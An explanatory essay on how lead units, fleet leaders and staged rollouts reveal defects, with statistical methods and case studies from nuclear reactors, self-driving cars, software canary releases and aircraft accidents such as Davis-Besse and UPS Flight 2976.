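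The ranking still did fairly well. By the end of 2002, most plants that had found leaks or made repairs were well above 12 EDY. Two exceptions were D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, which repaired a crack at 9.5 EDY, and Millstone 2 in Connecticut, which passed an inspection at 10.1 EDY but had cracks in three nozzles at 11.6. Several plants above 12 had no cracks, and Oconee 2 passed an inspection at 15.7 EDY before inspectors found leaks at 22.1. The formula was therefore better at choosing a group of plants to inspect than at predicting when a particular one would crack.

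Temperature may not explain all of this success. The plants with the hottest heads all came from one manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, so they may also have had similar metal and welds.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was one of the Babcock & Wilcox plants in the high category in 2001. By the end of November, every other plant in that group had found cracked nozzles. The NRC drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse down by December 31, but its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling planned for the end of March. They compromised on a shutdown date of February 16, 2002. FirstEnergy agreed to lower the temperature of the head in the meantime and then to test every nozzle.

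The inspection found cracks in several nozzles. As workers finished repairing one of them in early March, it tipped sideways, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Boric acid from the leaking nozzle had eaten a cavity about 5 inches wide and 7 inches long through the head. Only the vessel's stainless-steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, held back the cooling water. The lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the reactor would have lost cooling water if the lining had burst, and the core would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed.

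The ranking was right about Davis-Besse. The NRC later estimated that the plant had reached about 11.9 EDY in February 1996, around the earliest date when the nozzle could have started leaking. If the 2003 order had been in force then, FirstEnergy would have had to test the nozzles and examine the bare head repeatedly in the late 1990s, and would probably have caught the leak before the cavity became so deep. But the ranking was designed to estimate only the risk of cracking, not how much steel a leak would dissolve.

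The NRC had much weaker grounds for allowing the delay. The agency considered the chance that a nozzle would break off during the extra seven weeks, but not the chance that a leak had corroded the head. Yet tests had shown that boric acid could remove about 4 inches of steel a year, and French regulators had worried about this kind of corrosion since the leak at Bugey. GAO's consultants also criticized the NRC for not analyzing the uncertainty in its risk estimate. Even that estimate, which GAO considered too low, exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

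The agency also had misleading information about the head. In April 2001, FirstEnergy stated in slides for one of the NRC's commissioners that workers had cleaned and inspected the head at previous refuelings, but the workers had cleaned only part of it. Boric acid still covered the area around some nozzles, where it could hide a new leak.

The seven-week delay probably added little to the cavity. At 4 inches a year, boric acid would remove about half an inch of steel in that time, and GAO thought the corrosion had probably taken several years. A December inspection would almost certainly have found a large cavity too. The delay mattered because the reactor ran for seven more weeks with a thin lining holding back the water.

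The order that followed gave the ranking practical consequences, but it also encouraged operators to replace the heads that the ranking was meant to help monitor, because testing every nozzle was expensive and exposed workers to radiation. By March 2005, 14 American plants had replaced their heads, and many of the highly susceptible plants were choosing nozzles made of Alloy 690, which contains more chromium and resists this kind of cracking better.

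### The French cracks of 2021

On October 21, 2021, EDF told the French regulator, ASN, that ultrasonic tests had found flaws in the pipework of Civaux 1, a reactor then undergoing its second ten-year inspection. ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) reports that the flaws were at welded bends in the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water to the reactor in an emergency. Civaux 1 is one of the four N4 reactors, which were the newest operating in France at the time.

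Engineers first suspected thermal fatigue, cracking caused by repeated changes in temperature. They recognized stress corrosion, which ASN (2022) described as unexpected, only after cutting out a piece of pipe and examining it in a laboratory. The American formula did not apply to these pipes because they were stainless steel, not Alloy 600.

EDF had shut down Civaux 2 on November 19 to look for the same flaws. It stopped the other two N4 reactors, Chooz B1 and B2, for the same checks on December 16 and 18, according to ASN (2022). The older Penly 1, already shut for its third ten-year inspection, also had cracks, though smaller and less widespread than those at Civaux 1. By January 2022, five reactors were out of service. By October, EDF had shut down all the reactors it considered most susceptible.

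The main cause was the layout of the pipes. Slides presented to CLI Cattenom (2022), the local information commission for another French plant, attribute the cracking to this layout and to the stresses that temperature differences created in the pipes. Engineers found nothing wrong with the water chemistry and no link between the cracks and the welding procedures. Thermal stresses can arise, for example, when hot water sits above cooler water in a long horizontal pipe, because the top of the pipe then tends to expand more than the bottom. If the layout prevents the pipe from moving freely, the uneven expansion puts some of its welds in tension. A newer reactor with an unfavorable layout can therefore crack before an older one with a better layout.

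The cracks in the N4 reactors were up to 5.6 millimeters deep. According to ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2023), even small cracks in these pipes mattered because operators could not isolate the cracked sections from the reactor, so a leak would release radioactive water needed to cool the core.

Once engineers understood the role of layout, they could rank the fleet again. EDF (2022) drew up a list of priority reactors from all three of its power classes. But early in 2023, inspectors found new cracks at welds repaired during construction, some caused by stress corrosion and some by thermal fatigue. EDF then had to inspect hundreds of repaired welds across the fleet, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The ranking now depended on each weld's repair history as well as on pipe layout.

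The French regulator, ASN, reported in 2024 that similar reactors abroad did not seem to have cracking on the same scale as those in France. It had discussed the problem with its foreign counterparts, some of whom had ordered special inspections. In France, EDF's inspection program continued in 2025 and covered reactors of different series.

EDF found the cracks at Civaux during an ultrasonic inspection it had already scheduled, not because anyone had ranked the reactor as likely to crack. Inspecting only the highest-ranked reactors would therefore be risky. French inspectors had allowed for this risk in an earlier program on another Alloy 600 part, the plates that divide the water chambers in steam generators. Between 2001 and 2008 they planned to check the 26 plates they considered most susceptible and nine others chosen at random.

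## How many lead units are enough, and how far ahead must they run?

A single lead unit can reveal a defect that every unit shares, but it takes about 300 lead units to find a defect that only 1 percent of units have. The lead units must run far enough ahead to give the operator time to find the defect and repair the other units.

### Catching a defect that only some units have

Suppose a fraction p of a large fleet has a defect, and the operator picks n lead units at random. Each lead unit has a chance 1 − p of being sound. The chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of including at least one defective unit is

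1 − (1 − p)^n

Several of the fuel trials used four lead assemblies. If 1 percent of units have the defect, a group of four has only a 3.9 percent chance of including a defective one. The chance that n units include no defective ones is 0.99^n, which falls to 0.05 when n is log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 298.1. The operator therefore needs 299 lead units for a 95 percent chance of including at least one with the defect.

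| Share of units with the defect | Chance that four lead units include one | Lead units needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 94% | 5 |
| 10% | 34% | 29 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2,995 |

A small group of lead units gives much better evidence that a defect is common than that it is rare. At Catawba, three of the four mixed-oxide assemblies grew beyond their limit. If only a tenth of such assemblies grew that much, each independently of the others, the chance that three or more of the four would do so would be about 1 in 270.

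Imperfect inspection increases the number of lead units needed. If inspectors notice the defect in only half the units that have it, p is effectively 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, and the operator needs 598 lead units.

A small fleet needs somewhat fewer lead units. If five of 100 pumps have bad bearings, 45 lead pumps give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the five. A very large fleet with the same share of bad bearings would need 59 for the same chance. Since 45 pumps is almost half the small fleet, its operator might consider opening all 100.

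### What a clean record proves

The same formula shows how much an operator can conclude when nothing goes wrong. Suppose n trials produce no failures. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper bound is therefore about

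p = 3/n

When no unit in a sample has failed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of units. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations with no complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can be 95 percent confident only that the complication rate is below 3 percent. The exact formula is better for very small samples. For four lead assemblies with no failures, it gives an upper bound of 53 percent, so the trial rules out little except a defect in most of the fleet.

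Applying the rule to rare and serious failures takes a great deal of running. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that the maker of a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that the car does at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

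People can easily misuse the bound by treating it as an estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the bound becomes more pessimistic when people combine several risks. Suppose each of a machine's three parts has passed 300 tests. The rule gives a bound of 1 percent for each part, and adding these gives 3 percent for the machine. But if the parts' failure rates did add up to 3 percent, the chance of passing all 900 tests would be only about 1 in 8,000.

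*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that cautious upper bounds on failure probability can also lead to poor decisions later. For example, if an old design has run 100,000 times without failure and a new one 300 times, the new design's bound is more than 300 times higher, though most of that difference may reflect its shorter record. An operator who always chose the design with the lower bound would never switch to a new one.

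### Running longer instead of adding units

When parts wear out, an operator can replace some of the lead units with longer running. Engineers often describe lifetimes with the *Weibull distribution*, in which the chance that a unit survives to age t is

R(t) = exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η is the age by which 63 percent of units have failed. The shape parameter, β, determines how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is 1, the risk is constant and failures are random. If β is above 1, the risk rises as units wear out, and if it is below 1, the risk falls, as with early failures.

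Let L be the planned service life. The chance that n units all run for k lifetimes without failing is R(kL)^n, or

exp[−n(kL/η)^β] = exp[−(n × k^β)(L/η)^β]

This equals the chance that n × k^β units all survive one lifetime. One unit run for two lifetimes therefore gives as much evidence as eight units run for one lifetime if β is 3, but only as much as two if β is 1. The table shows how many units must survive to give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent will fail during a service life.

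| Length of test, in service lives | β = 1 (random) | β = 2 | β = 3 (wear-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 units | 299 units | 299 units |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| 3 | 100 | 34 | 12 |
| 4 | 75 | 19 | 5 |

With random failures, the operator needs a total of about 300 lifetimes of running however it divides them. A unit's second lifetime is no more dangerous than its first, so surviving it is no more informative. A part that wears out is much more likely to fail in its second lifetime, so surviving to the end of it is strong evidence that the first is safe. (The scatter factor for airframes also gives credit for long tests, but it assumes log-normal lives.)

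Engineers can't estimate β from a test with no failures, so they usually take it from earlier failures of similar parts. A wrong value can badly distort the result. Suppose they assume β is 3, run 12 units for three lifetimes without a failure, and conclude that fewer than 1 percent of units will fail in service. If β is really 1, the test has shown only that fewer than 8 percent will fail.

When lead units have run for less than a full service life, as most fleet leaders have, underestimating β rather than overestimating it makes an engineer overconfident. Ten units that each reach half their service life provide as much evidence as five full lifetimes if β is 1, but only 1.25 if β is 3. The cautious choice is therefore to assume a low β for a test longer than the service life and a high β for a shorter one.

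The FAA makes the same distinction when it assesses a problem in an airliner fleet. Its method uses one calculation for random failures and another for wear-out, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

All of this assumes that every unit's life comes from the same distribution. If a bad batch makes up 1 percent of the fleet, 12 lead units have only an 11 percent chance of including a unit from that batch, however long they run.

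### How far ahead is far enough?

A warning prevents failures only if

lead margin > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to design a fix + time to apply it

These must all use the same unit of measurement, so engineers must convert a margin in flights or cycles into time. Detection can take up much of the margin. With yearly inspections, for example, a crack that becomes visible just after one inspection goes unnoticed for almost a year.

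Suppose a factory delivers 10 machines a month, and the same part in each breaks after 36 months of use. The factory's lead machine started running before the first delivery, at the same pace as the others. When its part breaks, engineers need 12 months to find the cause and produce a better part. From then on, every new machine has the better part, and mechanics install it in 40 older machines a month, oldest first. The months in this table start from the first delivery.

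| | Lead margin of 6 months | Lead margin of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Part breaks in the lead machine | Month 30 | Month 18 |
| Better part is ready | Month 42 | Month 30 |
| Machines delivered with the old part | 420 | 300 |
| Machines that reach 36 months with the old part | 60 | 0 |

With the shorter margin, the first 60 customers' machines break before the factory can repair them. Each month of extra margin, up to 12, would save 10 machines. A lead machine that started on the day of the first delivery but ran twice as hard would also break in month 18, and would be as useful as one with an 18-month head start.

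The longer margin prevents every breakdown but still leaves 300 machines to repair. To avoid building any with the old part, the factory would need a 48-month margin, long enough to wear out the lead machine and fix the part before the first delivery. This is why concurrency was so expensive for the F-35B even though the test article was well ahead of every aircraft in flying hours.

The speed of repairs matters too. If mechanics could repair only five machines a month, at least 120 of the 300 would reach 36 months before being repaired, even with the 18-month margin.

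An operator can gain time by restricting use while engineers work on the fix. With the six-month margin, the oldest customer machine is 30 months old when the lead machine breaks. If all customers immediately halved their use, that machine would take 12 months to accumulate the last six months of wear, just long enough for the better part to arrive. The FAA takes a similar approach with airliners. If a quick review finds an urgent danger, it acts first and finishes the full analysis later, according to the National Academies.

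### Expanding a fleet on the strength of a clean record

The timing calculation works for a defect that appears at a known age. With random failures, the operator has to decide how many units to add knowing only that nothing has gone wrong so far. Koopman and Wagner describe this problem for self-driving cars in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about how safe the cars are, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to deploy them widely.

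Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose expanding the fleet gradually and calculating how much further running each period of safe operation can justify. They start with P, the engineers' confidence, before the fleet runs, that the system has no dangerous design fault. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have run this long without an accident. The chance that the fleet can now run for another k times as long without one is

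[P + (1 − P)s^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)s]

Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of no accident. If P is 92 percent and k is 5, the worst case is a fault that had about a 70 percent chance of staying hidden so far, and the chance of no accident is still about 95 percent. A much more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would be less likely to cause an accident soon.

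For a fleet of fixed size, one year of safe operation therefore justifies another five. A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the factory adds the same number of vehicles each month, total operation grows with the square of time. After t years, the further period h that the record supports satisfies (t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so

h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t

When k is 5, one year of safe operation supports only about another year and a half. This doesn't depend on how many vehicles the factory adds each month, as long as the number stays constant.

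A sudden increase in production shortens the period that the record supports. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run safely for two years, then the factory starts adding 10 a month. The period immediately drops to about 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

The method's weakness is that most of the 95 percent comes from the initial 92 percent, which is a judgment. Strigini (2025) shows how much doubt about a safety analysis can matter. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility of error. Safe operation gradually reduces this figure, but only if an error in the analysis would have shown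 up during that operation.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and the conditions stay the same. A single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will drive, and a summer trial provides little evidence about driving on ice. After a software change, earlier driving counts in full only if the change did not make the software less safe. Other researchers have begun to work out how much of the earlier record still counts after a change, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

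### Many observations from few sources

Counting trials overstates the evidence if the trials resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a new chatbot. One person's conversations tend to be about similar subjects, so the hundredth adds less information than a conversation with someone new.

Let ρ be the correlation between two conversations by the same person. If each conversation's result has variance σ², the average over one person's m conversations has variance

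(σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the conversations were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With 100 conversations each and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 conversations provide about as much information as 9,200 independent ones.

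More conversations with the same 1,000 people would hardly help. Each person counts for at most 1/ρ, or 10, independent conversations, however many they have, so 1,000 people count for at most 10,000. If 10,000 people had 10 conversations each instead, the total would still be 100,000, but it would carry as much information as about 53,000 independent conversations.

If none of the original 100,000 conversations contains a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of about 1 in 33,000, or about 1 in 3,000 with the equivalent number. The second bound is also uncertain, because we can't tell from a record with no failures how strongly failures cluster. In the extreme case, a fault affects every conversation with certain people and none with anyone else. The company has then in effect made 1,000 observations, and the fault could affect up to 1 in 330 people.

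Machines that share operating conditions can also give correlated results. The 16 chromium-coated rods at Vogtle 2 sat in the same water for the same three refueling cycles. If the correlation between their results (ρ) was 0.5, they provided about as much evidence as two rods in separate reactors.

An analyst can avoid estimating ρ by treating each source as a single unit. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 tasks. To calculate the margin of error, it drew 76 tasks at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and kept all the cases from each chosen task together. The variation among the 5,000 results therefore reflects how similar cases from the same task are.

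Ignoring correlation between tests becomes more misleading as failure-free tests accumulate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation with a cautious one that allows for correlated tests. Both give similar confidence at first. With more failure-free tests, confidence approaches certainty under the usual calculation but can eventually fall under the cautious one, because a very long run of successes may mean that the tests are mostly repeating one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds an exception for systems simple enough to have no faults. In its example, an assessor is 70 percent confident that a reactor protection system is fault-free, and further successes can't reduce the assessor's confidence.

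### False alarms

A larger lead group finds more defects but also produces more false alarms. An operator who stops deliveries after any failure among 299 lead units has a 95 percent chance of catching a defect that affects 1 percent of units. But if the design is sound and 1 unit in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, the operator has a 26 percent chance of stopping deliveries needlessly.

Waiting for a second failure lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 4 percent, but also lowers the chance of catching the real defect to 80 percent. Getting back to 95 percent would take 473 lead units and raise the false-alarm rate to 8 percent. For a failure that could kill someone, stopping after the first one is usually worth the false alarms. Waiting for the second makes more sense when a failure costs little and stopping costs a lot.

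Engineers can also cause false alarms in a canary release by repeatedly checking the data as they compare the old and new versions. A standard statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if engineers use it once, at a time they chose in advance. If they made 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. Repeated checks of the same growing set of data are not independent, so the risk rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

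*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix checked results repeatedly as data arrived because they wanted to catch faults early. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations.

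Their alternative is a *sequential test*, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen level however often engineers look. It raised no false alarms in the same simulations. The test draws a band of uncertainty around the share of observations that fall below each possible value, such as each possible delay before a film starts. For a single look at n observations, a standard half-width for this band is

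√[ln(2/α) / (2n)]

where α is the acceptable risk of error. For unlimited looks, the researchers use a wider band that the statisticians Howard and Ramdas derived:

0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n}

With 5,000 observations and α at 5 percent, the half-width is 1.9 percentage points for a band checked once and 3.9 for a band that can be checked at any time. Because the second band is roughly twice as wide, confirming a small difference takes about four times as much data. To compare two versions, engineers draw a band for each, using half of α, and raise an alarm if the bands stop overlapping at any value. This can reveal a fault that makes a few films start very slowly, even if the average delay hardly changes.

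The sequential test detects large faults quickly. In one Netflix release, it detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented films from playing on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's existing approach would have taken at least 30 minutes. A standard test could have caught these faults quickly if engineers had scheduled it for the first minute, but it would have been poor at finding smaller ones. The sequential test is useful because engineers don't have to guess the size of a fault beforehand.

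Hardware engineers use sequential methods too. Samaniego and Chong (1999), in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, note that some life tests have rules for making a decision based on early failures. Such rules can save time and test articles, but the first failure of a slowly wearing part may take years.

### When to stop waiting

A test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever on a sound product, so engineers also need a rule for deciding that the new version is good enough. In Lindon and colleagues' method, developers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, then end the test once they are confident that the true difference is smaller.

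The size of the difference to be ruled out has a large effect on the length of the test. With a single look at the data and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 3,500 observations of each version to rule out differences of more than 10 percentage points, and about 88,000 to rule out differences of more than 2 points. The sequential version requires even more observations.

Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by adjusting statistically for differences between users that have nothing to do with the new software. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that such an adjustment clearly shortened a canary test at a streaming company. Slow tests are also complicated by changes in viewing habits over the day and week. Lindon and colleagues suggest comparing each version's share of the events, which stays the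 same if both versions lose half their viewers overnight. The method comes from Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020).

No adjustment can reveal a fault that nobody in the lead group has encountered. Suppose an online service has 10 million sessions a day, and a new version causes a serious failure in 1 in 100,000 sessions. Engineers recognize the first failure at once but need a day to diagnose it and return everyone to the old version.

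| Share of sessions on the new version | Time for a 95 percent chance of a failure | Expected further failures during the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 1 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 10 |
| 100% | 43 minutes | 100 |

A smaller first group limits the number of failures after the first one. It can't prevent the first, because somebody has to encounter the fault before engineers can find it. If engineers could return users to the old version in an hour, starting with 10 percent of users would cause fewer than one further failure on average. A company with a fast, reliable rollback can therefore start with a larger group.

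Keeping most users on the old version also leaves them exposed to its faults. Suppose the old version has its own fault, which causes an equally serious failure in 1 session out of 20,000, and the new version fixes it. While 99 percent of sessions remain on the old version, about 495 fail each day, or nearly 1,500 over three days. If everyone had the new version, its fault would cause only about 300 failures in the same time. The company should still start with a small group, since it doesn't yet know how often the new version fails, but it has good reason to expand quickly.

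## Why do some defects reach the fleet in spite of lead units?

Lead units may not reveal a defect if the part that fails in the fleet is designed, made, used or maintained differently in the lead units. This can happen even when there are many lead units and they run far ahead of the fleet. Defects also get through when inspectors look too late, or when the people who receive a warning misjudge it.

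### The design changed after the test

On May 14, 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter flown by the British airline Dan-Air was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when the right half of its horizontal tail came off. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. In the official British report, *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, Wilkinson (1979) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in the rear spar, one of the beams that run the length of the tail.

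Boeing had fatigue-tested the smaller tail of the original 707-100 series, and the spar cracked only after 240,000 simulated flights. For the 300 series, Boeing made the tail longer and added a third member to the spar, between the top and bottom ones, to carry the load if the top one broke. It did not fatigue-test the new tail. US and British rules allowed a manufacturer to show by calculation alone that a structure was *fail-safe*, meaning it could survive the failure of any one main part.

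Flight tests then showed that the new tail twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of the light-alloy top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin took more of the load and passed it through the fasteners into the top of the spar. Boeing had already finished its main stress analysis, and it rechecked only the tail's static strength. On the aircraft lost at Lusaka, a crack started at a fastener hole after roughly 9,500 flights, or 4 percent of the number at which the test tail had cracked. It grew for about 7,200 more flights before the top of the spar broke. The tail then lasted no more than about 100 flights.

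The obvious remedy is to repeat the test after a design change. Wilkinson recommended that whenever a design changes significantly, regulators and manufacturers reassess whether the old data still apply. But a significant change can be hard to recognize. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, design changes meant to make the tail stronger under static loads also increased its fatigue loads.

A repeated test would also have needed the right loads. After the accident, Boeing measured the loads on a 707's tail and found that using the speed brakes after touchdown shook the tail about five times a second. The peak loads reached 80 percent of the highest load on a typical flight. Boeing's original fatigue analysis had left out this shaking, and a test based on that analysis would have left it out too.

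### The factory made the part badly

Testing a new design doesn't help if the factory doesn't follow the drawings. On November 2, 2007, an F-15C fighter of the Missouri Air National Guard broke apart at 18,000 feet. The pilot ejected and had a dislocated shoulder and a shattered arm, Fox News reported. Air Combat Command's *F-15 accident report released* (2008) attributes the breakup to the failure of the upper right longeron, one of four long metal beams that connect the cockpit section to the rest of the aircraft. That longeron cracked apart in a turn at seven times the force of gravity, and the other three then failed (Buzanowski, in *Air Force leaders discuss F-15 accident, future*).

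The longeron had a design life of 31,000 flight hours, longer than the Air Force expected to keep the aircraft. But the metal was several thousandths of an inch too thin in places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force found longeron cracks in nine more F-15Cs and manufacturing defects that could lead to cracks in another 182 F-15s, while Fox News put the number with defects at up to 163. A test article with correctly made longerons could not have revealed the problem, and a fleet leader could have revealed it only if its own longerons were defective.

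A factory can catch faulty manufacture by measuring a sample of parts from each production lot. This would have had a good chance of exposing the F-15 problem, because defective longerons were about 20 times as common as cracked ones and inspectors could have measured the longerons before the aircraft flew.

A sample can miss bad parts in the lot it comes from. If 5 longerons in a lot of 100 are too thin and inspectors measure 5 at random, they have a 77 percent chance of choosing only good ones. Finding one bad part helps them locate the others only if the defects follow a pattern. The cracked F-15 longerons came from no particular lot or batch of metal, and the aircraft dated from 1978 to 1985. Colonel William Wignall, who led the investigation, called the pattern "random". Measuring every part is safer when a failure can destroy the aircraft.

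Bad workmanship also contributed to the failure on Southwest Airlines Flight 812 in 2011, when a skin joint on the Boeing 737 tore open far earlier in the aircraft's life than engineers had expected. Older 737s with well-made joints could have falsely reassured the airline.

### The inspections were due too late

On November 4, 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground.

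Two metal lugs at the back of the pylon surround a bearing, and a bolt through the bearing connects them to the wing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs. The bearing's outer ring, called the race, had also broken in two. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue accounted for about 75 percent of the race's fracture surface and had started at a groove on the inside. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that earlier incidents had shown that a damaged race could change how the lugs shared the load, causing them to crack or bend.

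The lugs were due for a special inspection, with methods more sensitive than the naked eye, once an aircraft reached a set number of flights. In 2014 Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's manufacturer, asked the FAA to raise this threshold for 104 important structural parts, including the lugs, and the FAA agreed.

| | Flights |
|---|---|
| Another MD-11, when mechanics found a cracked lug in 2007 | 6,058 |
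| Original inspection threshold | 19,900 |
| The UPS aircraft at the time of the accident | 21,043 |
| Threshold after Boeing's request | 29,260 |

(The NTSB's preliminary report gives the later threshold as 29,200.) *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing wanted the change so that airlines could do more major maintenance at once. Under the original threshold, UPS would have had to inspect the lugs at least 1,143 flights before the accident. It is unclear whether the cracks were large enough to find by then. Even the original threshold was more than three times the number of flights made by the aircraft with the cracked lug in 2007.

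Boeing had supported the higher threshold with a fatigue-life calculation. If the calculation assumed a sound bearing, it could not predict how long a lug would last around a broken one. Taking apart retired aircraft can reveal such a mistake because it shows the actual damage. This would be especially useful for the MD-11's bearings, which are hard to inspect without removing the engine.

A few retired aircraft may all be sound even when others of the same type are cracked. After the Lusaka accident, airlines found cracks in the tail spars of 38 of the 521 aircraft with the 300-series tail, or about 7 percent. Two of the 521 picked at random would have had only a 14 percent chance of including a cracked one. Boeing took parts for its own investigation from two retired 707s and checked that they were structurally sound before testing them. Each aircraft had made about 20,000 landings, more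 than the one that crashed.

Teardowns also come late, because operators seldom want to dismantle an aircraft they could still fly. After the F-15 accident, the Air Force planned to stress-test an F-15 from the operational fleet to find hidden flaws, and expected results in about a year. But about a year after the accident, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported little urgency about the plan.

The MD-11s still in service now get new bearings every 4,000 flights, well below the 6,058 flights at which the lug had cracked on the other aircraft. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s in May 2026, while UPS retired its own. The NTSB (2026) said that month that it hoped to publish its final report, including the probable cause, by May 2027.

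### Lead units get better care

People tend to treat a lead unit better than an ordinary one. Utilities usually put new fuel in milder parts of the core, and engineers watch a test engine more closely than an airline can watch hundreds of engines in service. A lead unit may also last longer by accident. De Havilland's overloading strengthened its Comet test section, and some Trent 1000 engines were not exposed to the polluted air that corroded others.

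Ordinary maintenance also makes aircraft in service differ from the test article. On the aircraft lost at Lusaka, somebody had replaced several tail fasteners with a weaker type, and Wilkinson found no record of why. The weaker fasteners probably had little effect on the accident, but a test article maintained by the manufacturer's engineers would be unlikely to have them.

Inspecting some units at random, alongside the fleet leaders, brings in aircraft that have had average or poor care. It also helps when the operator is wrong about which units are most at risk. A ranking by age, for example, would have put the cracked reactors at Civaux last. After the Louisville accident, UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found broken races on three. If UPS had opened the mounts of five of those 26 aircraft at random when the races were already broken, it would have had a 49 percent chance of finding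 at least one of the three, or 78 percent with ten aircraft.

Random inspections are less useful when they are infrequent. Boeing recommended that 707 operators inspect the inside of the tail in detail on a quarter of their aircraft every 21,000 flight hours. The crack in the Dan-Air aircraft took about 20,500 hours, at that aircraft's average flight length, to break the top of the spar. An aircraft like it therefore had only about a one in four chance of a detailed inspection while the crack was growing.

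Inspecting more aircraft would not have solved the problem, because the inspectors couldn't get close to the front of the spar. According to Wilkinson, partial cracks were practically impossible to find by eye, even with a dye that seeps into them, unless inspectors knew exactly where to look. The routine external check was no better, since Boeing allowed 24 minutes for it on each half of the tail, including some unrelated items.

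### People misjudged the warning

Investigators of the Louisville accident found ten earlier bearing failures in the MD-11 fleet, which were ample warning. The first, in 2002, split the race and bent a lug. After a failure in 2007, Boeing's internal safety board decided that a broken bearing was "not a safety issue". It expected that the crack in the lug would hardly grow and that one lug would hold if the other failed.

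Boeing nevertheless designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in a 2008 letter. A 2011 update described four broken races on three aircraft but did not mention damage to the lugs. It also allowed airlines to replace a broken bearing with another of the old design. UPS read both letters and decided to do nothing more.

Boeing added a check for a protruding bearing race to its maintenance manual, but not to the FAA-approved schedule that would have required UPS to do it. An executive at the company that maintained the aircraft said UPS had asked its mechanics to look only for corrosion. Mechanics greased the pylon bearings 17 days before the accident. Even the check for a protruding race might have missed the defect, because a bearing can break without visibly moving, according to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11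 inspections*.

UPS says it relied on Boeing's assurance that the bearings did not threaten flight safety. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told Funk that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company all contributed to the accident. The evidence supports him, although the other three depended heavily on Boeing's judgment of the danger.

The reports were also scattered. Boeing received reports of seven of the ten failures and the FAA received reports of four, but only two failures were reported to both. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that news of the cracked lug in 2007 never entered the formal review process, and that the decision might have been very different if it had.

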